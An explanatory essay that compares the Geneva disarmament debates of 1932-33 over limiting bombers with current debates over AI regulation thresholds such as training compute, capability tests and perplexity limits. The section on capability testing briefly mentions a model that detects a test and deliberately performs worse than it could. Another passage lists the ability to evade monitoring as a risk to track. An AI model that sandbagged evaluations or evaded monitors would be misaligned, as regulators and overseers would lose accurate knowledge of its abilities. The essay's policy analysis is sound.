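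Other delegations wanted to ban bombing and thought the commission could list "bombing aeroplanes" as the most dangerous type. The commission replied that bombers could not "be designated by name", because air forces used the same aeroplanes for different purposes. In several important countries, bombing and scouting squadrons flew the same machine. A treaty that abolished bombers by name would have let a government keep them by calling them scouts.

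The remaining tests were physical characteristics, above all useful load, but the technical part of the commission's report gave little support to any single cut-off. An aircraft needed a useful load of 5,000 to 6,000 kilograms to do serious damage to permanent fortifications, and 1,200 to 3,000 kilograms to attack columns of troops in the open. But any aircraft with enough range could be effective against a city if it could lift its pilot and some incendiary or gas bombs. An upper limit on size would therefore have removed the aircraft best suited to attacking forts and bridges, while leaving many that could set fire to a town. The Dutch delegation added that an attacker could divide the bombs for one target among more aeroplanes, so each could be smaller.

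Geography made it even harder to set one limit for every country. Hungary's capital and industrial areas lay within a few kilometres of its borders, so aircraft with very little range could reach them. Austria likewise argued that aircraft useless for attacking another country could still be used to attack Austria. Bolivia had the opposite problem, that a limit could be too strict. Its delegation gave the country's average altitude as 4,000 metres, and engines and wings both lose much of their performance in thin air, so an aeroplane that was useful in Belgium and within the limit might not be useful in La Paz.

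The commission voted 23 to 12 to include these technical findings, but eleven delegations recorded reservations about the figures, which the report described as purely indicative. The Soviet delegation complained that the commission had refused to treat all military aircraft as offensive but had not said at what point an aircraft became offensive. The criticism was fair, because the General Commission had wanted a list of weapons it could abolish and instead received an account of what made aircraft effective.

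### Weight alone, or weight with power and wing area

The delegations did agree on one measure, unladen weight. They accepted it as an essential test for aeroplanes, as volume was for airships, and unanimously approved a provisional definition. It covered the complete aeroplane without crew, fuel, oil, cooling liquids or military equipment. An annex detailed the parts, down to the carburettor, radiator shutters and fixed fire extinguishers. It excluded extra fuel tanks and also safety slots, devices on the front of the wing that help prevent a stall, so that adding slots would not bring an aeroplane closer to the limit.

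Weight had practical advantages. An inspector could weigh an aeroplane, and its owner could not easily make it much lighter for the inspection and heavier afterwards. Large aircraft also usually lifted more than small ones. Eighteen delegations, including those of Britain, France, the United States and Japan, therefore thought weight was sufficient for practical purposes. They argued that wing area and especially horsepower were too easy to change, and that nobody could define horsepower satisfactorily or decide how much importance to give it.

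Twenty-one delegations disagreed, among them Germany, Italy, the Soviet Union, China, Sweden and Switzerland. They pointed out that two aeroplanes of the same unladen weight could carry very different loads if one had a more powerful engine or a different wing. So a government could respect a weight limit and still build better bombers every year. Some conceded that inspectors could not measure power and wing area as accurately as weight, but thought that three imperfect measures would be more reliable than one. Others did not want to settle the question until they knew what the limits would be.

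Each side was right about the weaknesses of the other's method, as the attempts to define horsepower show. An engine's power varies with altitude, fuel and the pressure at which air enters the cylinders. A League committee had produced a formula for measuring it in a standard way in 1931, and Italy proposed refining that formula. The Italian version had six constants, for different kinds of liquid-cooled, air-cooled and diesel engines, and a multiplier for engines with superchargers (pumps that force in more air). Because the calculation included the engine's weight, it also needed an allowance for manufacturers who replaced aluminium alloys with lighter magnesium ones. Italy could not supply values for the constants until the conference had chosen a maximum horsepower.

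The worry that power was easy to change proved correct. In 1940 the Rolls-Royce Merlin engines in British fighters gained roughly a quarter more power at low altitude from better fuel and higher supercharger pressure. An inspector's power measurement from the year before would have been badly out of date, although the engines looked almost the same.

The weight-only group also feared that limits on power and wing area might hinder "the sound development of technique". Air forces paid for much of the work on new engines, and airlines bought engines from the same firms. A ceiling on military horsepower could therefore have delayed engines that made passenger flying safer. A weight limit would instead have rewarded designers who got more lift and power from each kilogram. Warship builders had already responded to tonnage limits in this way. The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's *Deutschland*,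 launched in 1931, to 10,000 tons. Its builders used welding and diesel engines to save weight for heavy guns, but the ship still exceeded the limit.

The vote depended on more than engineering. Four of the largest air powers, Britain, France, the United States and Japan, preferred the looser test, as did France's allies in eastern Europe. All seven countries that had wanted to condemn military aviation as a whole preferred the stricter one. Royse had argued four years earlier that conferences limited weapons only where the limits suited military interests, and failed where they touched weapons that some states thought vital. The vote fits that view fairly well, but Italy and the Soviet Union had large air forces and still wanted all three measures, while Estonia and Siam, which had little to protect, were content with weight alone.

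### Three zones and two limits

Seven of the smaller powers tried to turn the measures into numbers. Belgium, Mexico, the Netherlands, Portugal, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland examined many of the aeroplanes then in use and concluded that no single line could separate the dangerous ones from the rest. They proposed three zones instead:

| Zone | Characteristics | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | Unladen weight above 1,500 to 1,600 kg (300 to 400 kg more for seaplanes) | Almost all are offensive, effective against defences and threatening to civilians |
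| Middle | Everything else | No simple rule can decide with certainty |
| Lower | At most 600 kg, 200 horsepower and 25 square metres of wing | None has these characteristics |

An aeroplane had to satisfy all three conditions to fall in the lower zone, and exceeding any of them moved it to the middle. The scheme thus used weight alone to identify dangerous aircraft and all three measures to clear harmless ones, which sensibly combined the two camps' arguments. Switzerland preferred an upper limit of 1,200 kilograms, and China, which thought the others' figure rather high, was inclined to agree.

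France also wanted two limits, which it had proposed in February without giving figures. No national air force could keep aircraft above the higher limit, and aircraft below the lower limit would be subject only to the general cap on numbers. A country could keep aircraft between the limits if it promised to put them at the League's disposal whenever the League acted against an aggressor under Article 16 of its Covenant. France accepted that this middle group would include both aircraft that threatened civilians and aircraft that a country needed for its defence. The same promise covered both, so nobody had to tell them apart. But the plan would have worked only if governments kept the promise in a crisis and the League could agree on who the aggressor was.

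### Four aircraft in the zones

Four aircraft of the early 1930s illustrate how much the middle zone mattered. The Tiger Moth was a light British trainer. Hawker made the Fury, a single-seat fighter, and the Hart, a two-seat day bomber, for the Royal Air Force. The Fokker F.VIIb/3m was a three-engined Dutch airliner with room for about eight passengers. The figures below are rounded from published specifications for common versions. Published empty weights do not follow the Geneva definition exactly, but the differences are too small to move any of these aircraft into another zone.

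| Aircraft | Empty weight (kg) | Horsepower | Wing area (square metres) | Useful load (kg) | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Havilland Tiger Moth | 510 | 130 | 22 | 320 | Lower |
| Hawker Fury | 1,190 | 525 | 23.4 | 390 | Middle |
| Hawker Hart | 1,150 | 525 | 32.5 | 940 | Middle |
| Fokker F.VIIb/3m | 3,050 | 900 | 67.6 | 2,150 | Upper |

The scheme handles the trainer and the large aeroplane easily. It would also have caught the RAF's heavy night bomber, the Vickers Virginia, which weighed about 4,400 kilograms empty. But it cannot separate the Fury fighter from the Hart day bomber. The Hart was slightly lighter and had the same horsepower, from a closely related engine. The stricter Swiss limit would not have helped, because both aircraft weighed just under 1,200 kilograms.

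The Hart could nevertheless lift more than twice as much, largely because its wing was about 40 per cent bigger. This supports the 21 delegations who said that weight alone was not enough. A wing-area limit of, say, 28 square metres would have distinguished these two aircraft, but a designer could easily have evaded it by fitting a smaller wing to a bomber and accepting a longer take-off and a faster landing.

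Italy's own proposal came closer to a workable distinction. It treated almost every aeroplane with two or more seats as offensive. A single-seater of the Fury's weight and power was exempt if it had at least 16 horsepower per square metre of wing, on the theory that a fighter has a powerful engine and a small wing. The Fury had about 22, so it would have been exempt. The Hart had just over 16 and would have counted as offensive only because it had a second seat.

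But the Italian test would also have put the Tiger Moth with the Hart among the weapons most threatening to civilians. Italy exempted two-seat school aircraft only up to 400 kilograms and 100 horsepower, and the Tiger Moth exceeded both limits. The classification had some basis, because in 1940 the RAF fitted Tiger Moths with racks for eight 20-pound bombs in case Germany invaded. Still, any air force would have found it hard to accept a treaty that put a basic trainer in the same class as a bomber.

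A fighter could also have two seats. When the Hart bomber entered service, it was faster than the fighters meant to intercept it, so the RAF ordered a fighter version, the Demon. Hawker developed another version, the Audax, to work with the army. These aircraft differed mainly in equipment, which the definition of unladen weight excluded. A government could have declared a squadron of Harts to be fighters or scouts, and an inspector could not have disproved it by weighing and measuring the aircraft.

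The Hart's useful load of about 940 kilograms also fell short of the 1,200 that the Air Commission thought a bomber needed even for attacking troops on the move. The RAF obviously still considered it a useful bomber. Either the commission had set its figures too high, or, as the Dutch suggested, air forces planned to make up for small loads with more aircraft.

Any fixed line would also have become outdated quickly. In 1932 the seven delegations could say that almost every aeroplane above 1,600 kilograms was offensive. The Hawker Hurricane, a single-seat fighter that joined RAF squadrons at the end of 1937, weighed more than 2,000 kilograms empty. If a treaty had fixed the line there in 1932, Britain would have had to break it, renegotiate it or do without one of the main fighters that defended the country in 1940. The five-year term that the Preparatory Commission had favoured in 1927 looks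 about right in hindsight.

### The British figures of 1932 and 1933

Britain joined those who wanted weight to be the only test. On 7 July 1932 the government told Parliament that it would propose a strict limit on the unladen weight of military and naval aircraft, a restriction on their numbers, and a ban on most bombing (Hansard, 1932). It gave no figures, and it excluded troop carriers and flying boats from the weight limit.

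Britain wanted these exceptions because of its empire. The government said that it relied on aircraft more than any other power to police undeveloped regions, and it thought it had already disarmed a good deal. Its front-line strength was little more than a fifth of what it had been just after the war, and Britain ranked fifth in number of military aeroplanes. But troop carriers were large aeroplanes with room for a heavy load. The Air Commission had estimated that a troop carrier needed a useful load of three to six tons, which was enough for a bomber to attack an airfield. The RAF's Vickers Victoria, which carried troops in the Middle East, shared much of its design with the Virginia bomber. Britain was asking other countries to accept a weight limit that would not apply to some of its own heaviest aircraft.

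The draft convention that Ramsay MacDonald, the British prime minister, presented at Geneva on 16 March 1933 allowed 500 military aircraft each to Britain, France, Italy, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States, fewer to smaller powers, and none to Germany. No military aeroplane could weigh more than three metric tons unladen, except troop carriers and flying boats.

This limit was almost twice what the seven delegations had suggested. It would have abolished the Virginia and other heavy bombers, but not the Hart, or even the twin-engined Boulton Paul Sidestrand. The Sidestrand was a medium bomber that weighed about 2,700 kilograms empty and carried around 475 kilograms of bombs. An air force that used its whole allowance for aircraft like it could have lifted nearly 240 tonnes of bombs in a single flight. German airships and aeroplanes had dropped fewer than 300 tonnes on Britain in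 the whole First World War.

The three-ton limit left room for fighters to grow, avoided the quarrel over horsepower, and was simple enough for inspectors to check with scales. But it applied only to military and naval aircraft, so an airline could still have bought any number of Fokker airliners, which weighed slightly more than three tons.

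## Training compute and other tests of a dangerous model

Lawmakers who want to regulate the most dangerous AI models have much the same problem as the delegates at Geneva. They worry about what a model can do, such as breaking into a power company's network, but nobody can tell that from its parameters. Most laws on advanced AI therefore start from training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Like an aeroplane's unladen weight, training compute is only a proxy for the danger, but developers can calculate it fairly easily.

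### Counting the operations

Language models learn by predicting text, which developers first divide into tokens (short words or pieces of longer ones). To predict each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. They then perform about four more per parameter to work out how to correct the model. This gives a standard estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

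Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024, is about this size.

Developers can also calculate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they achieve. An Nvidia H100 running at 40 per cent of its top speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 16,000 of them would need about 65 days to train the model in the example.

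The formula can mislead someone who knows only a model's total parameter count, because many recent models use just a fraction of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The total parameter count gives 6.0 × 10^25 operations, but the correct figure, based on the 37 billion, is 3.3 × 10^24. The European Union's threshold of 10^25 lies between the two.

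Inspectors at Geneva could at least have weighed an aeroplane. Someone with a copy of a model can count its parameters but cannot tell how many tokens its developer trained it on, so they cannot calculate its training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that existing rules rely on developers' own figures and no government has an independent technical means of checking them.

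### What the thresholds trigger

Three compute thresholds matter most in Europe and the United States. President Joe Biden set a fourth in an executive order, which Donald Trump revoked on his first day back in office.

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Position in December 2026 | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine in August 2026 | The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft |
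| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 | The developer must publish a report when it releases the model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 | Similar duties for large developers, with 72 hours to report an incident |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Revoked in January 2025 | Developers had to tell the federal government about their training plans and safety tests |

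The 400-billion-parameter model is well above the European training-compute threshold but at only about a third of California's. In California, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has passed a law on advanced models too.

The federal government has no compute threshold for models. In September 2026 Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Senate negotiators have drafted a stronger bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

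The rules in the table only require the developer of a large model to do more testing and reporting. None bans a model for its size, so a mistake in setting the threshold does less harm than it would have at Geneva, where the weight limit would have decided which aircraft governments had to scrap.

Some proposals for international agreements would ban models above a certain size. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of these proposals, four of which give figures. Their limits on training compute range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference. The weight limits proposed at Geneva were much closer together.

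### How efficiency erodes a threshold

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, so a fixed compute threshold catches less each year. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* combined results from about 40 benchmarks to give each of about 200 models a single capability score. It then compared leading models' scores with their training compute and found that the compute needed to reach the same capability fell about sixfold each year.

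At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will need far fewer within a few years:

| Years later | Operations for the same ability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

After about 15 months, a developer could match a model at California's threshold without reaching even the European one.

The sixfold figure is uncertain. It depends on describing a model's capability with one number, and developers can train a model to do well on particular benchmarks without making it better at much else. Some efficient methods also help mainly in large training runs, so a small developer may gain less from them. But a post on the forum LessWrong, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, argues for a rate ten times higher among developers catching up with an existing capability. A commenter objected that this result depended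 on a few models, including Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods.

Direct evidence now shows that capable models can stay under the threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that outside estimates had usually been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong post, reports that an Anthropic researcher later confirmed that the count included training after the initial stage. A reply to that post pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more than 10^26.

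The threshold in California's SB 53 therefore excluded most models from Anthropic, a leading developer, in the law's first year. Anthropic may still have to publish a safety framework because of its largest models and its revenue, but the law does not require a release report for a model under the threshold, however capable it is.

Governments can change their compute thresholds. The European Commission can update its threshold without a new law, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes, and a California state department must recommend changes every year, starting in 2027. But a threshold that fell as training became more efficient would soon reach small developers. If an hour on an H100 costs $2, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, while one of 2.8 × 10^24 costs less than $4 million, which many start-ups could afford. Most of the models above the lower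 threshold would be harmless by the standards of the day.

The Preparatory Commission considered five years a reasonable term for limits on aircraft. If the compute needed for a given ability fell sixfold each year, it would fall by a factor of almost 8,000 over that term.

### Computing that the laws do not count

A model gets its general knowledge in a long first stage called pretraining, in which it learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. The formula above covers only pretraining. California's law counts the compute used in both stages, but a developer has to keep careful records to calculate the total, because in reinforcement learning the model also uses a lot of compute to write its attempts.

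*Beyond Training* (2026) surveys the existing rules and finds that all of them attach duties to training compute and none to the compute used for inference, which means running the finished model. This gap was minor when models answered at once. It matters more now because many models reason at length before answering, and they usually do better on hard problems when they reason for longer.

Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. The 400-billion-parameter model therefore needs 4 × 10^14 operations for a 500-token answer, and about 200 times as many, 8 × 10^16, if it first writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning. A user could also run it on the same problem a thousand times and keep the best answer. The training compute counted by the law would still be 3.6 × 10^25 operations, whether a student used the model for homework or an intelligence service ran it day and night to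 look for software flaws.

The benefits of training compute can also pass from one model to another. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model picks up some abilities that took far more compute to produce. To try to address this, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered distilled models if the compute for them cost more than $5 million.

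### Testing what a model can do

A more direct method is to regulate models by their abilities. Testers give the model tasks that resemble the harm, such as finding a flaw in a copy of real software and writing a program to exploit it. If a model scored above a set threshold, a law could require the developer to add safeguards or could bar its release.

But the score depends on how the testers run the test. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of breaking into a target on each attempt, and the law sets the limit at 50 per cent. With one attempt per target, the model is well under the limit. With ten independent attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 per cent, which is over the limit. Ten attempts may be the more realistic test, because real attackers can try as often as they like, but a legislature would have no obvious reason to choose ten over a hundred.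 Negotiators at Geneva had similar trouble with horsepower.

A low score is also hard to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to bring it out, perhaps because they used poor tools or because the model detected the test and performed worse than it could. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* adds that tests cannot catch kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. By the time a finished model is tested, the developer's staff may already be using it and a thief could already steal it.

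Even careful testing sometimes fails to settle whether a model is dangerous. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could no longer rule out that the model could give dangerous help to someone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon. It had not established that the model could do this, but it applied its stricter safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic had written its own rule and was free to be cautious. A regulator that imposed such safeguards on an unwilling company would probably have to defend the decision in court.

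Existing laws use capability tests mainly as a second step. The EU AI Act's systemic-risk rules formally apply to models with "high-impact capabilities". Training compute above 10^25 floating-point operations only creates a presumption that a model has them, and the developer then has to test it. California makes large developers publish how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, but lets them choose the tests and the passing scores.

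### Revenue and spending

Laws can also select developers by size. California's threshold of $500 million in revenue is practical because accountants already measure revenue, and companies of that size can afford a safety team. It also spares universities and most start-ups. But revenue is a better measure of a company's ability to comply with a law than of how dangerous its models are. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing yet to sell would fall below the threshold.

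Training cost is a more direct test of danger. In 2024 California's legislature passed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. At $2 per chip-hour the two thresholds nearly coincide, because 10^26 operations cost about $140 million. If the price of computing halved, the same run would cost $70 million and would no longer be covered. Cost is an even less stable measure than compute because it falls with the price of chips as well as with better methods. Companies can also dispute which expenses count toward a model's training cost.

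Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, partly because he thought a law covering the largest and most expensive models might miss smaller, specialised ones that were just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the training compute threshold of 10^26 operations but replaced the test of training cost with a test of company revenue.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before, with lower scores indicating better predictions.

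Suppose a test text has three tokens, and a model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product of these probabilities is 1/64. The perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4, so the model was as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model might give the same tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, for a product of 1/16 and a perplexity of about 2.5. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of the perplexity, called log-perplexity or loss. It is 1.39 for the weaker model and 0.92 for the better one.

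*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) summarises OpenAI figures that Pachocki published. On OpenAI's test data, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

OpenAI's chief scientist wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to promise not to pass a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that he did not say where the first limit should be.

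Perplexity's main advantage over compute is that it measures the result of training. If a developer learns to train an equally good predictor with a sixth of the computing, the compute count falls but the perplexity stays the same. A perplexity limit therefore does not weaken as pretraining becomes more efficient.

The measure would also have picked up a recent acceleration. OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times faster, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the testing organisation METR. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the recent one. The data may exaggerate the change. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026),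 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI admits its set of test data is small.

### The case against a perplexity limit

Kaplan replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but raised three objections to using loss as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives the details.

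His main objection is that loss misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. The OpenAI models he cites differ more:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
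| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.90 would have prohibited GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. GPT-4o and o1 resemble the Hawker Fury and Hart, which weighed about the same but could carry very different loads.

Kaplan also argued that developers could change the measured loss by altering the mix of training data or the format of the test. And a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he thought could be the more dangerous way to make progress. Tonnage limits on warships similarly led builders to put their effort into whatever the treaty did not count.

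Comparing companies is also difficult. OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own code, so only the slopes of their curves are comparable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), by researchers at the AI Futures Project, plays down this problem because an outside body could assemble a single test for all companies. The researchers worry more about cheating. A developer under a perplexity limit would want its model to look worse than it was. For example, it could build a very capable model that never wrote the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text would be infinite. An auditor would catch this immediately but might miss a subtler trick.

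Larsen and his co-authors also point out that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force. If the limit then lapsed or someone stole the unused methods, progress could jump. They still support the proposal because it would slow development for a time and the parties could improve the standard later.

It is uncertain how much a perplexity limit would slow development. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models had equal perplexity. Their capability still rose about half as fast as that of the best open-weight models overall (plausible range 35 to 75 per cent). If the same is true of the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the figure would apply directly to them, because companies under a limit would put more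 work into everything it did not restrict.

### Compute as a first filter

Each of the other measures fixes some weakness of compute but adds problems of its own. Compute is the only measure that a developer knows roughly before training begins; loss and test scores are available only once training is under way. A government can therefore use compute to ask for a risk assessment or an audit before the run starts, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends.

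A compute threshold also keeps the number of cases small. According to the same paper, only a few companies can carry out the largest training runs, and each does so only once or twice a year. A regulator with a small staff could examine every one closely. Other developers would not need a lawyer or a test to know that the law didn't apply to them.

These are good reasons to use compute to decide which models to examine, but much weaker reasons to treat every model below the threshold as safe. *Beyond Training* reaches a similar conclusion, describing compute thresholds as a useful pre-screen that does little to govern a model after training. Kaplan's figures suggest that 10^26 has become too coarse even for a pre-screen. The European threshold probably catches more of the models that matter, but it also creates more paperwork for companies whose models turn out to be harmless.

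Compute is not evidence of a developer's purpose. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) considers it a more promising model input than data or algorithms for telling civilian from military work, but concedes that chips used for climate modelling can also run simulations for military planners.

### One measure or several

The argument between Pachocki and Kaplan resembles the one in the Air Commission between delegations that wanted to limit weight alone and those that also wanted to count horsepower and wing area. Pachocki allowed for other measurements alongside perplexity, but he made a single number central because developers could share it and the public could follow it. Kaplan would rather track several things, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. His list is closer to the danger itself, but rival companies would have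 to agree on a definition for every item.

At Geneva, four of the largest air powers preferred the looser test. Self-interest is harder to find in OpenAI's case, because its models' loss has been falling quickly and a limit on loss would restrict OpenAI itself.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that any single threshold will disappoint people because most risks rise gradually, while a threshold divides developers sharply into those with duties and those without. The seven smaller powers at Geneva responded to the same problem by leaving a middle zone between dangerous and harmless aircraft.

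European law takes a similar approach. The Commission presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, though the developer can contest this. Its guidelines generally do not treat a model trained with less than about 10^23 operations as general-purpose. Developers of models in between have lighter duties, such as documentation, but the Commission can still classify one of these models as a systemic risk because of its abilities, its number of users or other evidence.

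In the European Union, the Commission decides the doubtful cases, and a company that wants to sell there has to accept its decision or challenge it in court. The seven powers, by contrast, named no one to decide cases in their middle zone, and a government that disagreed about its own bombers could have refused to sign. A treaty that banned AI models above a certain size would have the same problem, because every doubtful model would become a dispute between governments over military advantage.

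## How quickly an airliner could become a bomber

MacDonald's draft convention of 1933 limited the weight of military aeroplanes but not of airliners. How much this mattered depended on conversion time, the time between a government's decision to use civil aircraft for attack and their being ready for a raid. At Geneva, the French delegates thought an airliner needed only weapons, while the Bulgarians thought a country without an air force could hardly use its airliners for war. Each claim was true of some attacks. Setting fire to an undefended city took very little preparation, but a long campaign against a country with modern fighters required years of preparation.

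### Groves's argument from carrying capacity

Groves argued in *The Times* on 22 March 1922 that airliners could easily be converted into bombers. An aeroplane that carried passengers, he wrote, could carry "an equivalent weight in bombs" the same distance at the same speed, so any efficient airliner could become an efficient bomber (quoted in Holman, *The shadow of the airliner*, History News Network, 2006).

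The three-engined Junkers Ju 52/3m, which first flew in 1932, could carry about the same weight in passengers as in bombs. The airliner seated up to 17 people, who would weigh 1,530 kilograms at 90 kilograms each with luggage. The bomber version carried up to about 1,500 kilograms of bombs.

Unlike an airliner, which can refuel where it lands, a bomber has to carry enough fuel for the return flight. A Ju 52 with a normal range of about 1,000 kilometres could therefore attack targets no more than 500 kilometres away, or less after allowing for wind and detours. From Berlin it could have reached Prague or Copenhagen, but not Paris or London. Extra fuel would have extended its reach but reduced its bomb load by the same weight.

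Groves's argument was also more natural in 1922 than later. Just after the war, nearly all airliners were former bombers, as Holman points out in Airminded's *Alien airmen and will-o'-the-wisp bridges*. Handley Page also developed a bomber, the Hyderabad, from an airliner, the W.8. In February 1934, the U.S. Naval Institute's *Air Transport and Security* still described transports as convertible into second-line bombers.

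In their memorandum of April 1932, the French went further than Groves and treated weapons alone as enough to turn an airliner into a bomber. The Air Commission's figures seemed to support them. The heaviest useful load was 27,000 kilograms for civil aircraft and 15,000 for military ones, which implied that the world's largest potential bomber was an airliner.

But the civil figure almost certainly refers to the Dornier Do X, a flying boat with twelve engines. Dornier built only three. A loaded Do X could barely climb above 500 metres, and the first one took nearly ten months to travel from Germany to New York in 1930 and 1931, with long stops for repairs. Although it had the largest useful load in the world, no air force would have sent it over a defended city, because it would have been an easy target for anti-aircraft guns.

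### The parts of a bomber

An airliner already had the most expensive part of a bomber, the airframe and engines, along with fuel tanks, instruments and often a radio. But a bomber that carries its load inside needs an opening in its belly, and in most airliners the cabin floor and main wing beams were in the way. Mechanics could hang bombs underneath instead of cutting into the structure, but the added drag reduced speed and range.

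Bomb racks were simple devices that held bombs on hooks, which the crew released by cable or electric current. A competent workshop with the drawings could probably have made a set in a few days. If the racks were already in storage and the aircraft had attachment points, fitting them might have taken only hours.

Aiming was harder, because a bombsight has to allow for the aircraft's height and speed and the wind, and only specialist firms made good ones. The aimer also needed a clear view ahead and below, but on a three-engined airliner one engine filled the nose, so the aimer had to work from further back. This was a serious handicap when bombing a bridge but hardly mattered when bombing a city.

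Defensive guns required more work on the aircraft, because the fuselage needed openings with strong mountings around them. They also reduced the bomb load, since two gunners with their weapons and ammunition might weigh 250 kilograms, a sixth of what a Ju 52 could carry. A government could leave the guns out if it expected no fighters or planned to attack at night.

An airline had no bombs. A hundred converted airliners, each carrying a tonne on each of ten raids, would have needed 1,000 tonnes, more than three times what Germany dropped on Britain in the First World War. A country without munitions factories would have needed many months to make that much, and its neighbours might well have noticed. An attack with small incendiaries would have needed a far smaller weight of bombs.

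Airlines had aerodromes, mechanics and weather reports, but they spread their aircraft along their routes. An air force had to gather its aircraft within range of the target, with bomb stores, armourers (the mechanics who load and maintain weapons) and officers to plan the attack. An airline that suddenly cancelled its services and sent its fleet to a few frontier aerodromes would have given some warning.

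### Crews and squadrons

The main dispute at Geneva was about trained personnel. Bulgaria told the Air Commission that countries without an air force would find it "very difficult, if not impossible" to use civil aircraft, because they had no personnel trained for it. Hungary argued that such a country could not incorporate civil aircraft into its armed forces, since it had no military aircraft for them to join. The Soviet delegation thought the report need not mention civil aircraft, because they were not weapons, but it considered a converted aircraft as offensive as one built for war. These statements are all in the League of Nations report of June 1932.

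Bulgaria and Hungary had a motive for saying this, because the peace treaties had already taken away their air forces and they did not want new restrictions on their airlines. Still, their argument was sound for countries in their position. Airline pilots could navigate and fly in bad weather, in some cases better than military pilots, but they had not learned to fly in large formations under fire. Gunners and bomb aimers also needed training that no airline gave.

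The argument was weak when applied to Germany, which had the same legal status. Between 1925 and 1933 the German army secretly trained pilots and observers at Lipetsk, in the Soviet Union, and many of Germany's airline pilots had flown in the war. In *Aviation in Peace and War* (1922), Sykes, the former head of British civil aviation, expected supremacy in the air to go to an "airfaring community". Germany was well placed by that standard. In 1928 its airliners flew more than three times as many miles as Britain's, according to figures from the British air minister Samuel Hoare that Holman cites.

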